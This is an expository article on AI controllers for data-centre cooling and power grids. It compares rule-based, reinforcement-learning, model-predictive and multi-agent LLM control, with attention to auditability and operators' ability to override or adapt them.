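# Agentic AI controllers for critical infrastructure, and the demand that operators can audit and adapt them

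## How infrastructure is controlled and where an AI controller fits

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers public safety or essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. Automatic controllers do most of the minute-to-minute work, while people in control rooms supervise them. An agentic controller gives part of this work to AI agents, which are programs built around a trained model that can assess a situation, choose a step and carry it out. Engineers have proposed such controllers for power grids and for the cooling plants of large data centres, often using several agents with separate jobs instead of a single neural network whose decisions are hard to inspect. The proposals come with demands for auditability, meaning that someone can establish afterwards what the controller did and why, and for human adaptability, meaning that the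 people in charge can correct it, change it or operate without it. How hard either demand is to meet depends on which part of the plant the AI runs, so this section first describes the ordinary control equipment.

### The control loop

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Its basic unit is the control loop. As the US standards institute NIST describes it in its 2023 guide to OT security, a sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor acts to reduce the difference. A household thermostat is an example.

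A larger one is the cooling plant of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) simulated a plant based on Frontier's design to compare ways of controlling it. Liquid coolant runs through the server cabinets and picks up heat. Twenty-five distribution units pass that heat to a central hot-water system, and cooling towers release it outdoors with fans and evaporation. A local controller in each unit holds the coolant at its setpoint, say 25 °C, by letting in more or less cold water. A slower loop, called supervisory control, chooses that setpoint, and the local controller follows it without checking whether it is sensible.

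The supervisory rule that Naug and colleagues used as their baseline is simple enough to follow by hand. They adapted this "trim and respond" rule from a guideline for building ventilation. Every two to five minutes, it counts cooling requests from the cabinets. A cabinet counts as three requests if it has been above its critical temperature for two minutes, two if it is above its warning temperature, and one if its servers are more than 85% busy and still warming. If the total is zero, the setpoint rises by 0.1 °C, which saves energy. If the total is two or more, the setpoint drops by 0.3 °C for every request. A single request changes nothing, and the setpoint always stays between 18 and 30 °C. The rule lowers the setpoint faster than it raises it, which suits expensive hardware. For example, one cabinet in the warning band takes the setpoint from 25.0 to 24.4 °C, and the rule then needs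 six cycles with no requests, or 12 to 30 minutes, to bring it back up.

A similar rule controls the towers, using the coolant rule's output as its input. When the coolant setpoint falls to 18.9 °C or below, close to its minimum, the tower rule starts lowering the target temperature for the water leaving the towers. Evaporation cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which depends on humidity, so the rule keeps its target at least 2.8 °C above that.

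The operator watches this on a screen that shows temperatures, trends and alarms, and can change a setpoint or a parameter of the rule. The operator can also take the loop out of automatic operation. NIST calls this manual mode, in which people control the system completely.

### The Purdue model and the time each layer has

Plants of any size stack many such loops. The usual way to describe the stack is the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. It sorts equipment by function into levels from 0, the physical devices, to 5, the corporate network. The cooling-plant entries below are illustrative, and the times are approximate because speed only loosely follows function.

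| Level | What it contains | In the cooling plant | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometers, valves, pumps, fans | Continuous |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that run one loop or a few | The controller that holds the coolant at its setpoint | Milliseconds to seconds |
| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory software and operators' screens | The trim-and-respond rule | Seconds to minutes |
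| 3: site-wide supervisory | Data archives and management of the whole site | Records from every cabinet and tower, maintenance forecasts | Minutes to a shift |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate planning and office IT | Energy budgets, expansion plans | Days to months |

Power grid control covers a wider span of time than control of a cooling plant, and its fastest actions leave much less room for error. *Thinking fast and slow* (Mathur, 2026) gives 16 to 32 milliseconds for the action of a protection relay, the device that trips a circuit breaker when the current is too high. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the response when a power station fails, which comes in stages. The spinning mass of the remaining generators immediately supplies the missing energy, which slows the generators and lowers the grid's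 frequency. Over the next seconds, primary control feeds more energy to the turbines and stops the fall, but leaves the frequency off its proper value. Automatic generation control then adjusts the generators' setpoints over tens of seconds to minutes to restore the frequency. Dispatch is slower, and sets how much each station should produce and at what cost. Choosing which stations to run at all takes hours, and planning takes days or longer.

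These figures are typical values, and sources differ on some of them. Mathur puts automatic generation control on a timescale of seconds, while *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and grids, puts it at minutes. The paper also notes that data centres run internal control loops in microseconds and milliseconds, so a disturbance inside one can end before the grid's slower loops detect it.

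The gap in timescale between neighbouring layers matters more than any one number. Dall'Anese and colleagues call this separation the foundation of large-scale grid operation, because it lets engineers treat stabilisation, frequency and cost as separate problems. Engineers designing dispatch can assume that primary control has already finished, and those designing primary control can treat the dispatch schedule as constant. The trim-and-respond rule relies on the same separation, since it assumes that the valve has brought the coolant to the last setpoint before it picks the next. Dall'Anese and colleagues also describe research that would narrow the gaps by using batteries and solar inverters, which can respond much faster than turbines. They warn that a controller can use that speed safely only if its designers have modelled the physical effects that it will encounter at that speed.

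### Four ways to choose a setpoint

Rule-based control is the most common method, and trim and respond is one example. Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ThermoLLM*, describe such rules as simple, interpretable and easy to install, but poor at adapting to changes in weather, occupancy or the building itself. Model-based optimisation, whose standard form is model predictive control, calculates setpoints instead of following fixed rules. At every step, it uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict the effects of different setpoint sequences over the coming hours. It picks the sequence that best meets its objective within the limits, applies the first step and then repeats the calculation. The results depend on the accuracy of the model, which someone has to build and keep calibrated.

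Reinforcement learning (RL) skips the explicit calculation and trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In the cooling-tower experiments of Naug and colleagues, the controller received the power drawn by each part of each tower, the temperature of the water leaving it and the outdoor wet-bulb temperature. Its action was to change the water setpoint, and its reward was the negative of the towers' total power consumption. Two million training steps produced a neural network with 9,610 adjustable parameters, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI but already too many for an operator to work out the reason for an action by reading them. Bhatt and colleagues list RL's practical drawbacks as needing a lot of experience, being sensitive to the exact reward and transferring poorly from one building to another.

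The newest method uses a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can produce plans, explanations and commands for software. Bhatt and colleagues built an LLM controller for a simulated office floor with five zones. Every 15 minutes, it gives the LLM the current readings, a description of how the rooms and equipment connect, and a log of the previous ten steps. The LLM returns a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone, and ordinary software checks them against the permitted ranges before the simulator applies them. The LLM does not have to be trained on that particular building. However, Bhatt and colleagues report that earlier LLM controllers were slow and gave inconsistent results.

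An LLM becomes an AI agent when software lets it act repeatedly. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or using a tool, and updates its memory. Several agents can share the work, as in *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), where six of them divide the scheduling of computing jobs. Definitions differ on how much an agent may do alone. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), an agent proposes actions "but does not execute them unilaterally". That is a sound rule for a power station, but the definition of an agent should not depend on one particular safeguard. A more useful definition is that an AI agent is software that repeatedly uses a model to read a situation, choose a step and carry it out through tools, whatever approvals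 its designers require.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) distinguishes autonomy, the ability to act unaided under a fixed control law, from agency, the authority to change that law while the system is running. An agent is therefore no more autonomous than a thermostat, but it has more agency. The trim-and-respond rule is fully autonomous and has no agency. A program that could change the rule's step from 0.3 °C to 0.5 °C would have a little agency, one that could replace the rule with an optimiser would have more, and one that could change tonight's goal from saving power to protecting the hardware would have a great deal. The four methods can therefore be nested. For example, an agent might leave a conventional optimiser alone most of the time and occasionally change its objective.

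### Why the speed of an LLM matters

Eslami and Yu write a controller's output as

$$u(t) = \pi\big(I(t-\tau)\big),$$

where $I$ is the information available to the controller, $\pi$ is the rule that turns information into action, and $\tau$ is the time the decision takes. In words, every action answers the state of the plant as it was $\tau$ seconds ago. If little has changed since then, no harm follows. If the plant has moved on, the correction may push in the wrong direction, and the next one may overshoot the other way, as anyone knows who has adjusted a shower at the end of a long pipe.

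For LLMs, $\tau$ is large. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a survey of AI in mobile networks, gives 200 milliseconds to several seconds for one answer from a model of 30 to 70 billion parameters on a single high-end chip. Even 200 milliseconds is at least six times too long for a protection relay. Agents take longer because they gather data, call tools and often query the model more than once. In *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025), an agent took about 11 to 14 seconds to check a device's status and 25 to 32 seconds for harder requests, such as managing a group of devices. A 32-second delay is harmless when setpoints are 15 minutes apart, because it takes up less than 4% of the interval. It takes up more than a quarter of the shortest trim-and-respond cycle, which is tolerable for water that warms slowly.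 It would use most or all of the time available for automatic generation control at the fast end of its range. Primary control would have finished long before the agent answered.

LLMs are slow because they generate text, and other machine learning models can be much faster. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) tests a decision transformer, a model related to the LLM that outputs control actions instead of words, on a simulated grid of 140 nodes. Choosing an action and running two safety checks on it takes about 10 milliseconds, against a limit of 4 seconds. An LLM takes tens of milliseconds to generate each token (a word or part of one), so a 100-token answer takes seconds. Faster chips and smaller models will shorten this time and allow LLMs to be used at lower, faster layers of control. But a relay needs a guaranteed worst case more than a good average, and these improvements will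 do less to reduce the variation between answers.

Slow reasoning can still shape a fast response if it happens beforehand. *GridPilot* (2026) traces one second of operation at a 10-megawatt AI cluster that is committed to shedding 2 megawatts whenever the grid needs it. A wind plant fails and the cluster receives a signal. Within a millisecond, a small program looks up every processor's new power limit in a precomputed table, and by the sixth millisecond it has sent the limits out. Power has typically moved 95% of the way to its new target after 97 milliseconds. The predictive layer responds to the new state and rebalances the load at about one second. The cluster meets its deadline because the fast path bypasses that layer. An LLM could plausibly help prepare the table or revise it every hour, but it would be too slow to operate between the signal and the processors.

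That leaves the supervisory layers, levels 2 and 3, as the natural place for an LLM-based controller in a plant, and most designs put it there. But having enough time to respond is only a minimum condition. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from security agencies led by the US agency CISA, places typical LLM use higher, in the business levels 4 and 5.

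### Digital twins

Nobody wants to find out on a working supercomputer what an untested controller does, so developers use a digital twin: a simulation of a particular physical system, kept close enough to it that they can test actions there first. The twin in the work of Naug and colleagues is a set of physical equations for Frontier's cooling loops. For each group of servers the core of it amounts to

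$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - G\,(T - T_{\text{coolant}}),$$

where $T$ is the temperature of the servers, $C$ is the heat they can store, $P$ is the heat they generate and $G$ measures how readily heat passes into the coolant, which rises with the flow. Give the twin a new coolant setpoint and a recorded day of computing load, and it returns the temperatures and the power bill that would follow.

That definition depends mostly on what counts as "close enough". Naug and colleagues report that the underlying model had been validated against Frontier's actual operation, but they then added valves for individual groups of servers, to give learning algorithms more to control, and ran their main comparison on five cabinets instead of the full plant. These changes made the model a good test bench but a less exact twin of Frontier. The grid study with the decision transformer uses the same term for a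 much coarser model, which merges 48 generators into a single equivalent machine. Merging them makes the model fast enough to consult at every step, but it also means the model cannot show whether a particular line is about to overload. A claim that an action was tested "in the digital twin" therefore means little unless one knows which effects the twin leaves out.

### Auditability and human adaptability

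Auditability means that a third party can reconstruct from records what the system measured, decided and did, and who authorised it. Suppose an auditor wants to know why the cooling plant's valve closed at 02:14. Under the trim-and-respond rule, the answer takes three lookups. The local controller's log shows that the coolant was at 25.0 °C and the setpoint had just risen to 25.1 °C, so the controller let in less cold water. The supervisory log shows that the setpoint rose by one step because no cabinet had requested cooling. The configuration history shows who chose a step of 0.1 °C, and when. With an RL controller, the first lookup works as before, but the second shows only that a neural network chose the setpoint. An auditor can run the network again on the same inputs and confirm that it gives the same setpoint, but this doesn't provide a reason that an operator could dispute. An LLM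 agent does give reasons in fluent prose, but they may not be the true reasons for its decision.

Al-Refai and colleagues add that the records must let an investigator assign a decision to a responsible person or component, a requirement that engineers easily forget. This is easy when the decision follows a single rule written by one engineer, but harder when it results from models, tools, stored memories and several people.

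Human adaptability is the ability of operators to correct and reconfigure the controller, and to run the system without it, as conditions change. The test is whether the night shift can run the plant with the AI off. The term has no settled definition, and the literature uses "adapt" in different ways. Eslami and Yu use it to mean that the controller adjusts its own parameters. Al-Refai and colleagues list the ability to adapt to disturbances as one feature of a trustworthy agentic system. The CISA guidance focuses on staff, who may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLMs in heating and cooling, comes closest to covering both the controller and the staff. It states that operators need to "understand, override, and audit" automated decisions.

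The definition has to cover both people who can adapt and a controller that people can change, because a plant can easily have only one. A utility might buy a controller that its engineers can reconfigure in plain English, but have nobody on the night shift who has ever set a coolant temperature by hand. Another might have an experienced crew and a controller that only the vendor can alter. In a cooling plant, the lack of skill may do little harm for one night. An operator who knows nothing about wet-bulb temperatures can hold the coolant at a cautious 20 °C, which wastes some electricity but keeps the servers safe as long as the cooling towers can keep up. Grid operators have no equally cautious fixed setting, because supply has to match demand all night and the right setpoints at three in the morning are wrong by six.

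## The single learned optimiser and what it hides

The demand that operators can audit and adapt AI controllers is largely a reaction to opaque optimisers. An opaque optimiser is a single controller, usually a trained neural network, that turns measurements into actions without steps a person can inspect. Data-centre cooling has two examples, a fully published one in simulation and a well-known one in working plants.

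### Building an RL controller

An RL problem has a state (the measurements the controller receives), an action (what it may change) and a reward (a number that scores the result). Training produces a policy, the rule that turns states into actions. It looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

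The simulated Frontier plant of Naug and colleagues contains two such problems. One is the cooling-tower problem from the previous section. Each tower consists of several cells, and with two towers of two cells each, as in the main experiments, the state comes to seven numbers. Written out, the reward is

$$r_t^{\text{tower}} = -\sum_{i,j} P_{ij},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the power drawn by cell $j$ of tower $i$.

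The other problem lies inside the server cabinets. A blade group is a set of servers that share one branch of the coolant loop, and each cabinet has three. The controller receives the temperature and heat load of every group. It returns a coolant setpoint, a pump flow rate and a valve opening for each group. The openings must add up to one, because they divide a single flow. The reward is

$$r_t^{\text{blade}} = -\sum_{i,j} T_{ij},$$

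where $T_{ij}$ is the temperature of group $j$ in cabinet $i$, so cooler servers always score better.

Naug and colleagues trained both policies with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm. It runs the current policy in the simulator for 2,048 steps and compares the rewards with a second network's predictions. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make actions that did better than predicted more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. Two million steps allow about a thousand updates. Training the tower and blade-group policies together worked badly, so they were trained independently. The two policies influence each other only through the simulated plant.

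Training on the real plant would be impractical with this method, because two million steps at one every five minutes would take 19 years, and many of the early actions would be bad. Even after training in simulation, Naug and colleagues envisage trials on a small physical test rig, then a "shadow" period in which the software logs its choices without acting on them, and only then supervised control of a non-critical part of a data centre.

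### DeepMind's cooling controller

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind started from the records of real plants instead. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that advised operators. Neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by that of its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommendations would not break operating limits. In a live test, cooling energy fell by 40%. The overhead, the part of PUE above 1, fell by only 15% because it also includes energy uses other than cooling.

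The operators learned from the advice, for example that spreading the load over more machines could save energy, but carrying it out took too much effort, so DeepMind let the software act. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new system. Every five minutes it took a snapshot of the plant, predicted the effects of many possible actions, rejected those whose outcome it could not predict confidently, and chose the best of the permitted ones. It checked that action against the operators' list of limits before sending it to the site, where the local control system checked it against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time.

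Gamble and Gao reported that savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. The 2016 and 2018 results don't show that direct control did worse than advice, because they were measured differently. The 2016 test switched the recommendations on and off at one site, while the 2018 figure compares energy per unit of cooling with past performance. DeepMind had also deliberately limited the new system to a narrower operating range.

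Whether this was RL at all is disputed. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it as RL, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. The best evidence comes from Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, a joint project of DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane. They call their own algorithm RL and similar to the one in Google's data centres. But it has no policy network. Every five minutes it generates up to 100,000 candidate actions that respect 59 written limits, and then picks

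$$\arg\min_a\ \mu_E(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_E(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u_c.$$

Here $\mu_E$ is the average of several neural networks' predictions of energy use, $\sigma_E$ is how much the networks disagree, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an action. The condition accounts for disagreement in the same way when checking predictions against 24 limits $u_c$ on quantities such as temperatures and flows. The controller occasionally tries a less certain action to gather data. An operator can read every limit, but not the networks that predict whether an action will stay within it.

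Luo and colleagues tested the controller for three months at each of two sites, alternating it daily with Trane's rules. It saved 9% at a university's chiller plant and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Both figures are well below 40%, but the comparison was stricter, and engineers had tuned the competing rules beforehand.

Other companies have built similar systems. The 2024 review lists a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe, where RL took control of the heating and cooling in 2020, and a system that the Canadian telecoms company TELUS built for its own sites. The Japanese companies NTT Data and Daikin planned to begin a trial in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. Most of the research has stayed in simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*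 (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 control studies from their abstracts and found that 18 relied on simulation alone and only 5 reached physical hardware or a production site.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says Google's 2016 result remains the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that operators may learn little about their own sites from such figures. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres for 2025, compared with 1.54 in an industry survey. Google's average also reflects building and equipment design, so it cannot show how much the AI contributes.

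### Four meanings of "opaque"

People who call these controllers opaque may have any of four problems in mind, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

The most familiar problem is that the network's weights have no readable meaning. In one example from Naug and colleagues, a cabinet's three blade groups were at about 42, 41 and 38 °C, with heat loads of 47, 47 and 32 kilowatts. The policy sent the largest share of coolant, 41%, to the third group, which was the coolest and had the smallest heat load. It also chose a coolant setpoint of 41 °C, which was warmer than that group. The reward in this example does not include energy savings, so the warm setpoint has no obvious purpose. These choices may be a clever response to something in the plant's dynamics or a mistake, and nobody can tell which by looking at the weights. Copying a policy into a decision tree gives an engineer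 something to read, but the copy is only approximate.

Unreadable weights can hide serious faults. Luo and colleagues found that an early version of their model predicted energy use well while almost ignoring the proposed action. It had learned mainly from Trane's fixed rules, which seldom varied their actions, so the weather and the building's load were enough for a good prediction. This made the model useless for choosing between actions, but the usual accuracy score did not reveal the fault. The team found it by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected, for instance that running two chillers at low load wastes energy. They turned several dozen such relationships into automatic tests and used the combined score to decide whether to deploy a new model. Anyone buying a learned controller could ask for similar tests, which don't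 require interpreting the model's weights.

A second problem is that the reward settles trade-offs before the controller runs. The tower reward of Naug and colleagues has no temperature term, the blade-group reward has no power term, and no one wrote down how many kilowatts a degree is worth. When the researchers replaced only the tower rules with RL, using a different training algorithm, the towers used 12% less power, which is a good outcome by the tower reward. But the share of time that blade groups spent in their intended temperature range fell from 77% to 45%.

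The reward's boundary also matters. Luo and colleagues scored the energy use of the whole chiller plant, and their controller learned to run the towers harder in some conditions because colder water let the chillers work more efficiently. A reward that counted only tower power would have penalised this. The discount factor is another choice. Naug and colleagues set it to 0.95 for the towers and 0.80 for the blade groups, which gives effective horizons of roughly 20 and 5 steps. Luo and colleagues used a fixed look-ahead period instead of discounting, partly because facility managers find it easier to understand. An operator who receives only the finished network, without the training code, cannot recover any of these choices.

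Even with a perfect reward, a controller could perform badly outside its training conditions. The data set that Naug and colleagues supply with their simulator records the heat load and weather of a cold day. A policy trained on it has no data from a humid August afternoon, when the high wet-bulb temperature limits how far the towers can cool the water. Real plants also change over time. Luo and colleagues saw temperature sensors drift and then jump when someone recalibrated them, and chillers lose efficiency as dirt built up and regain it after cleaning. DeepMind's practice of rejecting uncertain actions helps, since the predictions of networks trained from different starting points tend to differ in unfamiliar situations. But the networks all learn from the same data, so their predictions can also match and be wrong.

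Finally, a change of priority may require retraining. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCoPilot*, simulated 40 days at a data centre whose temperature limits changed on day 14 and whose servers changed on day 28. A conventional RL controller needed ten days of retraining after a change while still running the data centre, and during that time the temperature strayed up to 4 °C outside its limits. Their system uses a second network that takes the new limits and server load as inputs and immediately produces the weights of a suitable policy. It kept average violations below 0.1 °C, though it works only within the range of conditions it was trained on. The need to retrain is the part of opacity that most directly affects operators' ability to adapt a controller, because a night shift that wants a more cautious setting when a pump sounds wrong can't wait ten days for it.

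The learned controller designed by Luo and colleagues avoids this last problem because its limits sit outside the networks. Engineers can tighten a limit, and the next search will stay within it.

### Optimisers that can be inspected

An optimiser need not be opaque in most of these ways. Model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a model of the plant and replans at every step, can run a data centre with its objective written out in full. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested it on a Google server floor with dozens of air-handling units. Every 30 seconds, their controller chose fan speeds and valve openings to minimise

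$$\sum_{\tau,i}\Big[\sum_s q_s\big(x_i^s[\tau]-x_{\text{target}}^s\big)^2+\sum_c r_c\big(u_i^c[\tau]-u_{\min}^c\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term penalises air temperatures and pressures $x$ that miss their targets, and the second penalises running fans and valves $u$ above their minimum. The sum covers every air-handling unit $i$ and every step $\tau$ of the plan. The weights $q_s$ and $r_c$ set the trade-off between meeting the targets and reducing running cost, and an auditor can ask who chose them. The constraints are just as explicit: a permitted range for every fan and valve, a maximum change per step, and a linear model of how the floor responds.

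Each coefficient of that model has a physical meaning, such as how much a given fan changes the pressure at a nearby sensor. Changing a priority means changing a number. When the researchers moved the temperature target during a run, the temperatures followed quickly and with little overshoot.

The controller cost about 9% less to run than the existing ones, but each test lasted only about a day, and the existing controllers were cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cold. The worry about unfamiliar conditions also applies to MPC, because a linear model is reliable only near the conditions in which engineers fitted it. But the error is easy to see, because the model predicts a temperature every 30 seconds and a sensor then measures it.

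Power grids have a counterpart in optimal power flow, the standard calculation for dispatch. It finds the output $p_g$ of each generator that minimises total cost, $\sum_g c_g(p_g)$, while matching supply to demand at every point of the network and keeping every line, generator and voltage within its limits. In its common linear form, the solution also gives each limit a shadow price, the amount that slightly relaxing it would save. An operator who asks why an expensive gas plant is running while a cheap wind farm is held back can therefore get an answer they can check and dispute, for example that a particular line is full and another megawatt of capacity on it would save $40 an hour.

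Operators therefore have more options than a black box or a team of AI agents. A neural network is the weaker baseline, so proponents of an agentic design that is easier to audit than one should also show what the design offers over MPC or optimal power flow. There are real gaps for it to fill.

The biggest obstacle to model predictive control (MPC) is the model. Luo and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning because they thought MPC would need a detailed physical model that someone had to build, validate and maintain for each building. Lazic and colleagues instead learned a linear model from three hours of cautious random adjustments, but their server floor had a regular layout. A chiller plant is harder to model because its machines switch on and off, and it behaves differently when the outside air is cold enough to cool the water without them. DeepMind's controllers plan with neural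 networks by testing sampled actions, so Li and colleagues' claim that neural-network models of a data centre cannot be used directly in MPC is too strong as a general rule. However, sampling may miss the best action, and using a neural network means the design again contains weights that operators cannot read.

Someone also has to write the objective and its constraints, which can be wrong even though they are easy to inspect. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, so at times no action was permitted, and the engineers had to work out with Trane which limits were necessary.

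Speed at scale is the other difficulty. Ogura, Wan and Kasahara (2018), in *Model Predictive Control for Energy-Efficient Operations of Data Centers*, showed that with a standard data-centre model the problem can be made convex, so a solver can find the best answer efficiently. Many real problems don't have this form. The full alternating-current equations make optimal power flow non-convex, and every machine that can be on or off doubles the number of combinations to consider.

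One response is to divide the work. *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) describes a scheme that gives each air-conditioning unit its own predictive controller, which is possible because each unit mainly affects the racks near it. Smaller problems are quicker to solve, so engineers had a reason to split up control even without language models or a need to explain decisions.

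## How a team of agents senses, analyses and acts

Most teams of LLM agents divide control by job, whereas a plant that gives each air-conditioning unit its own predictive controller divides it by machine. In these teams, one agent reads the sensors, another chooses an action, and others check the action, carry it out or explain it to the operator. *DCcluster-Opt* treats the ability of human operators to audit, understand and adapt such a controller as a core requirement, and proposes a team of agents as the way to meet it.

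In one design, six agents work in a fixed order to schedule computing jobs across several data centres. A sensor agent turns raw numbers into a labelled record. An analyst agent writes a strategy, such as moving work to a site with low-carbon electricity, and a planner turns the strategy into a decision for every waiting job. A validator checks the plan, an executor submits it, and a monitor summarises the outcome for the analyst's next round. A related design for liquid cooling has more parts and a looser order.

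### The agents in the cooling design

Naug and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge call their agent platform LLM-LC. Its agents communicate over a message bus, a shared channel where a program publishes a message once and every program subscribed to that kind of message receives it. The sender doesn't need to specify the recipients, so engineers can add an agent without rewriting the others, and a logging program can copy the traffic.

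The table lists the components. Where the design does not explicitly specify a component's input or whether it uses an LLM, the entry is inferred from the component's job.

| Component | What goes in | What comes out | LLM involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor agent | Plant or digital-twin readings; the control agent's actions | Cleaned readings for the other agents; commands to the equipment | Probably not |
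| Control agent | Cleaned readings | Coolant setpoint, pump flow and valve openings | Yes, alone or with an RL policy |
| Maintenance agent | Temperature trends and equipment health | Warnings, predicted failures and recommended repairs | Possibly |
| Agent monitor | The other agents' performance and computing use | Suggested improvements to the agents | Possibly |
| Configuration agent | Requested changes | New control parameters and new settings for the LLM agents | Possibly |
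| User-interface agent | Actions, system status and trends | Explanations and dashboards | Yes, for the explanations |
| Orchestration agent | Messages and errors from all agents | Coordination and error handling | Possibly |
| Mathematical toolbox | A request for a calculation | A result with a confidence interval | No |

The last column is uncertain because the descriptions differ. Naug and colleagues describe "specialized, LLM-powered agents", while Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Agentic LLM-Based Digital Twin for Liquid Cooling* separates agents that use an LLM from agents that don't. Its LLM agents handle reasoning, planning and control decisions, and the others handle monitoring and the connection to equipment. That division makes sense because some tasks, such as converting a temperature from kelvin to Celsius, don't need a language model.

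The control agent starts as an ordinary RL policy. Naug and colleagues run the trained policy in the simulator, record what it does in each state and fine-tune an LLM to do the same. They give more weight to some states than others, using

$$l(s)=\log\pi^*(a^*\mid s)-\min_a\log\pi^*(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the RL policy and $a^*$ is the action it takes in state $s$. The weight is large when the policy strongly prefers its chosen action to the least likely alternative, so the LLM sees more examples of firm decisions. The fine-tuning leaves the LLM's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones.

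This means the control agent has learned its job from the kind of opaque optimiser that the design is supposed to improve on. The agent is an LLM with far more weights than the small network it copies, and its inner workings are no easier to read. Any gain in auditability therefore has to come from the messages and tools around the agent.

The mathematical toolbox contains validated models of the cooling system and its heat flows. Naug and colleagues say it keeps decisions physically plausible and safe, but it can do so only if the agents call it and act on the result, and the published description doesn't require them to do either.

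The toolbox also needs a component that calculates quantities the sensors don't measure, because a sensor agent can't pass them on. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) tests agents on a simulated ten-rack hall with about 910 columns of data, but hides some physical states from them, such as the temperatures of the metal base plates that absorb the servers' heat. The paper's simulated power grid has no voltage sensor at three of its 14 substations.

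The complete cooling team is still mostly a proposal. Naug and colleagues presented it under the heading "Vision" in a December 2025 talk, and their experiments tested the RL policies, the LLM copies and the explanations separately. *Carbon-Aware RL-LLM Control for Energy-Efficient Liquid-Cooled HPC Data Centers*, a follow-up by Naug, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, goes further and uses eight specialised agents on the simulated Frontier plant. The agents exchange messages partly through Redis, a fast data store.

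### One rise in heat load, message by message

Suppose a large computing job starts in one cabinet, and the heat load of its second blade group jumps from 22 to 45 kilowatts. Naug and colleagues do not define the individual messages, so the following sequence is a reconstruction from the agents' roles. The new readings and the commands come from one of their examples, but the 22-kilowatt figure is invented.

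1. **Plant to sensor agent.** The thermometers on the three blade groups read 307.20, 306.74 and 309.77 kelvin. The power readings give heat loads of 21.6, 44.8 and 33.7 kilowatts.
2. **Sensor agent to bus.** The agent cleans the data and publishes the temperatures as 34.1, 33.6 and 36.6 °C, together with the loads. The second group now has the largest load but is still the coolest, because its servers have only just begun to warm.
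3. **Control agent to toolbox, and back.** The control agent can ask how hot the second group will become if nothing changes. The toolbox returns an estimate and a confidence interval.
4. **Control agent to bus.** The agent publishes five numbers: valve openings of 0.19, 0.61 and 0.20, a coolant setpoint of 22.4 °C and a pump flow of 25.5 kilograms per second. The second group will get 61% of the coolant.
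5. **Orchestration agent to sensor agent.** The orchestration agent makes sure that the action reaches the sensor agent, and handles the error if the control agent fails to answer. An action gate, which checks a proposed action before it reaches equipment, would fit here.
6. **Sensor agent to equipment.** Despite its name, the sensor agent also sends out the commands. In a working plant they would travel over a standard building or industrial protocol such as BACnet or Modbus. The valves move, and the local controller lets in cold water until the coolant reaches its setpoint.
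7. **Maintenance agent to bus.** This agent has received the same readings and can check whether the jump is real or a meter has failed. If it finds a mismatch, it publishes a warning.
8. **User-interface agent to operator.** The operator's screen shows the new load, the changed valves and a written explanation.
9. **Agent monitor to bus.** The monitor reports how long each agent took, and may suggest an improvement. The configuration agent sends nothing unless someone asks for a change.

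The maintenance agent's check is difficult because it requires precise temperature measurements. The three loads add up to 100 kilowatts, which would warm 25.5 kilograms of water per second by about 0.9 °C. If the meter were wrong and the second group still produced 22 kilowatts, the water would warm by about 0.7 °C. The agent would have to detect this 0.2 °C difference, so the check is limited by the accuracy of the thermometers at the cabinet's inlet and outlet, and an LLM would add little to it.

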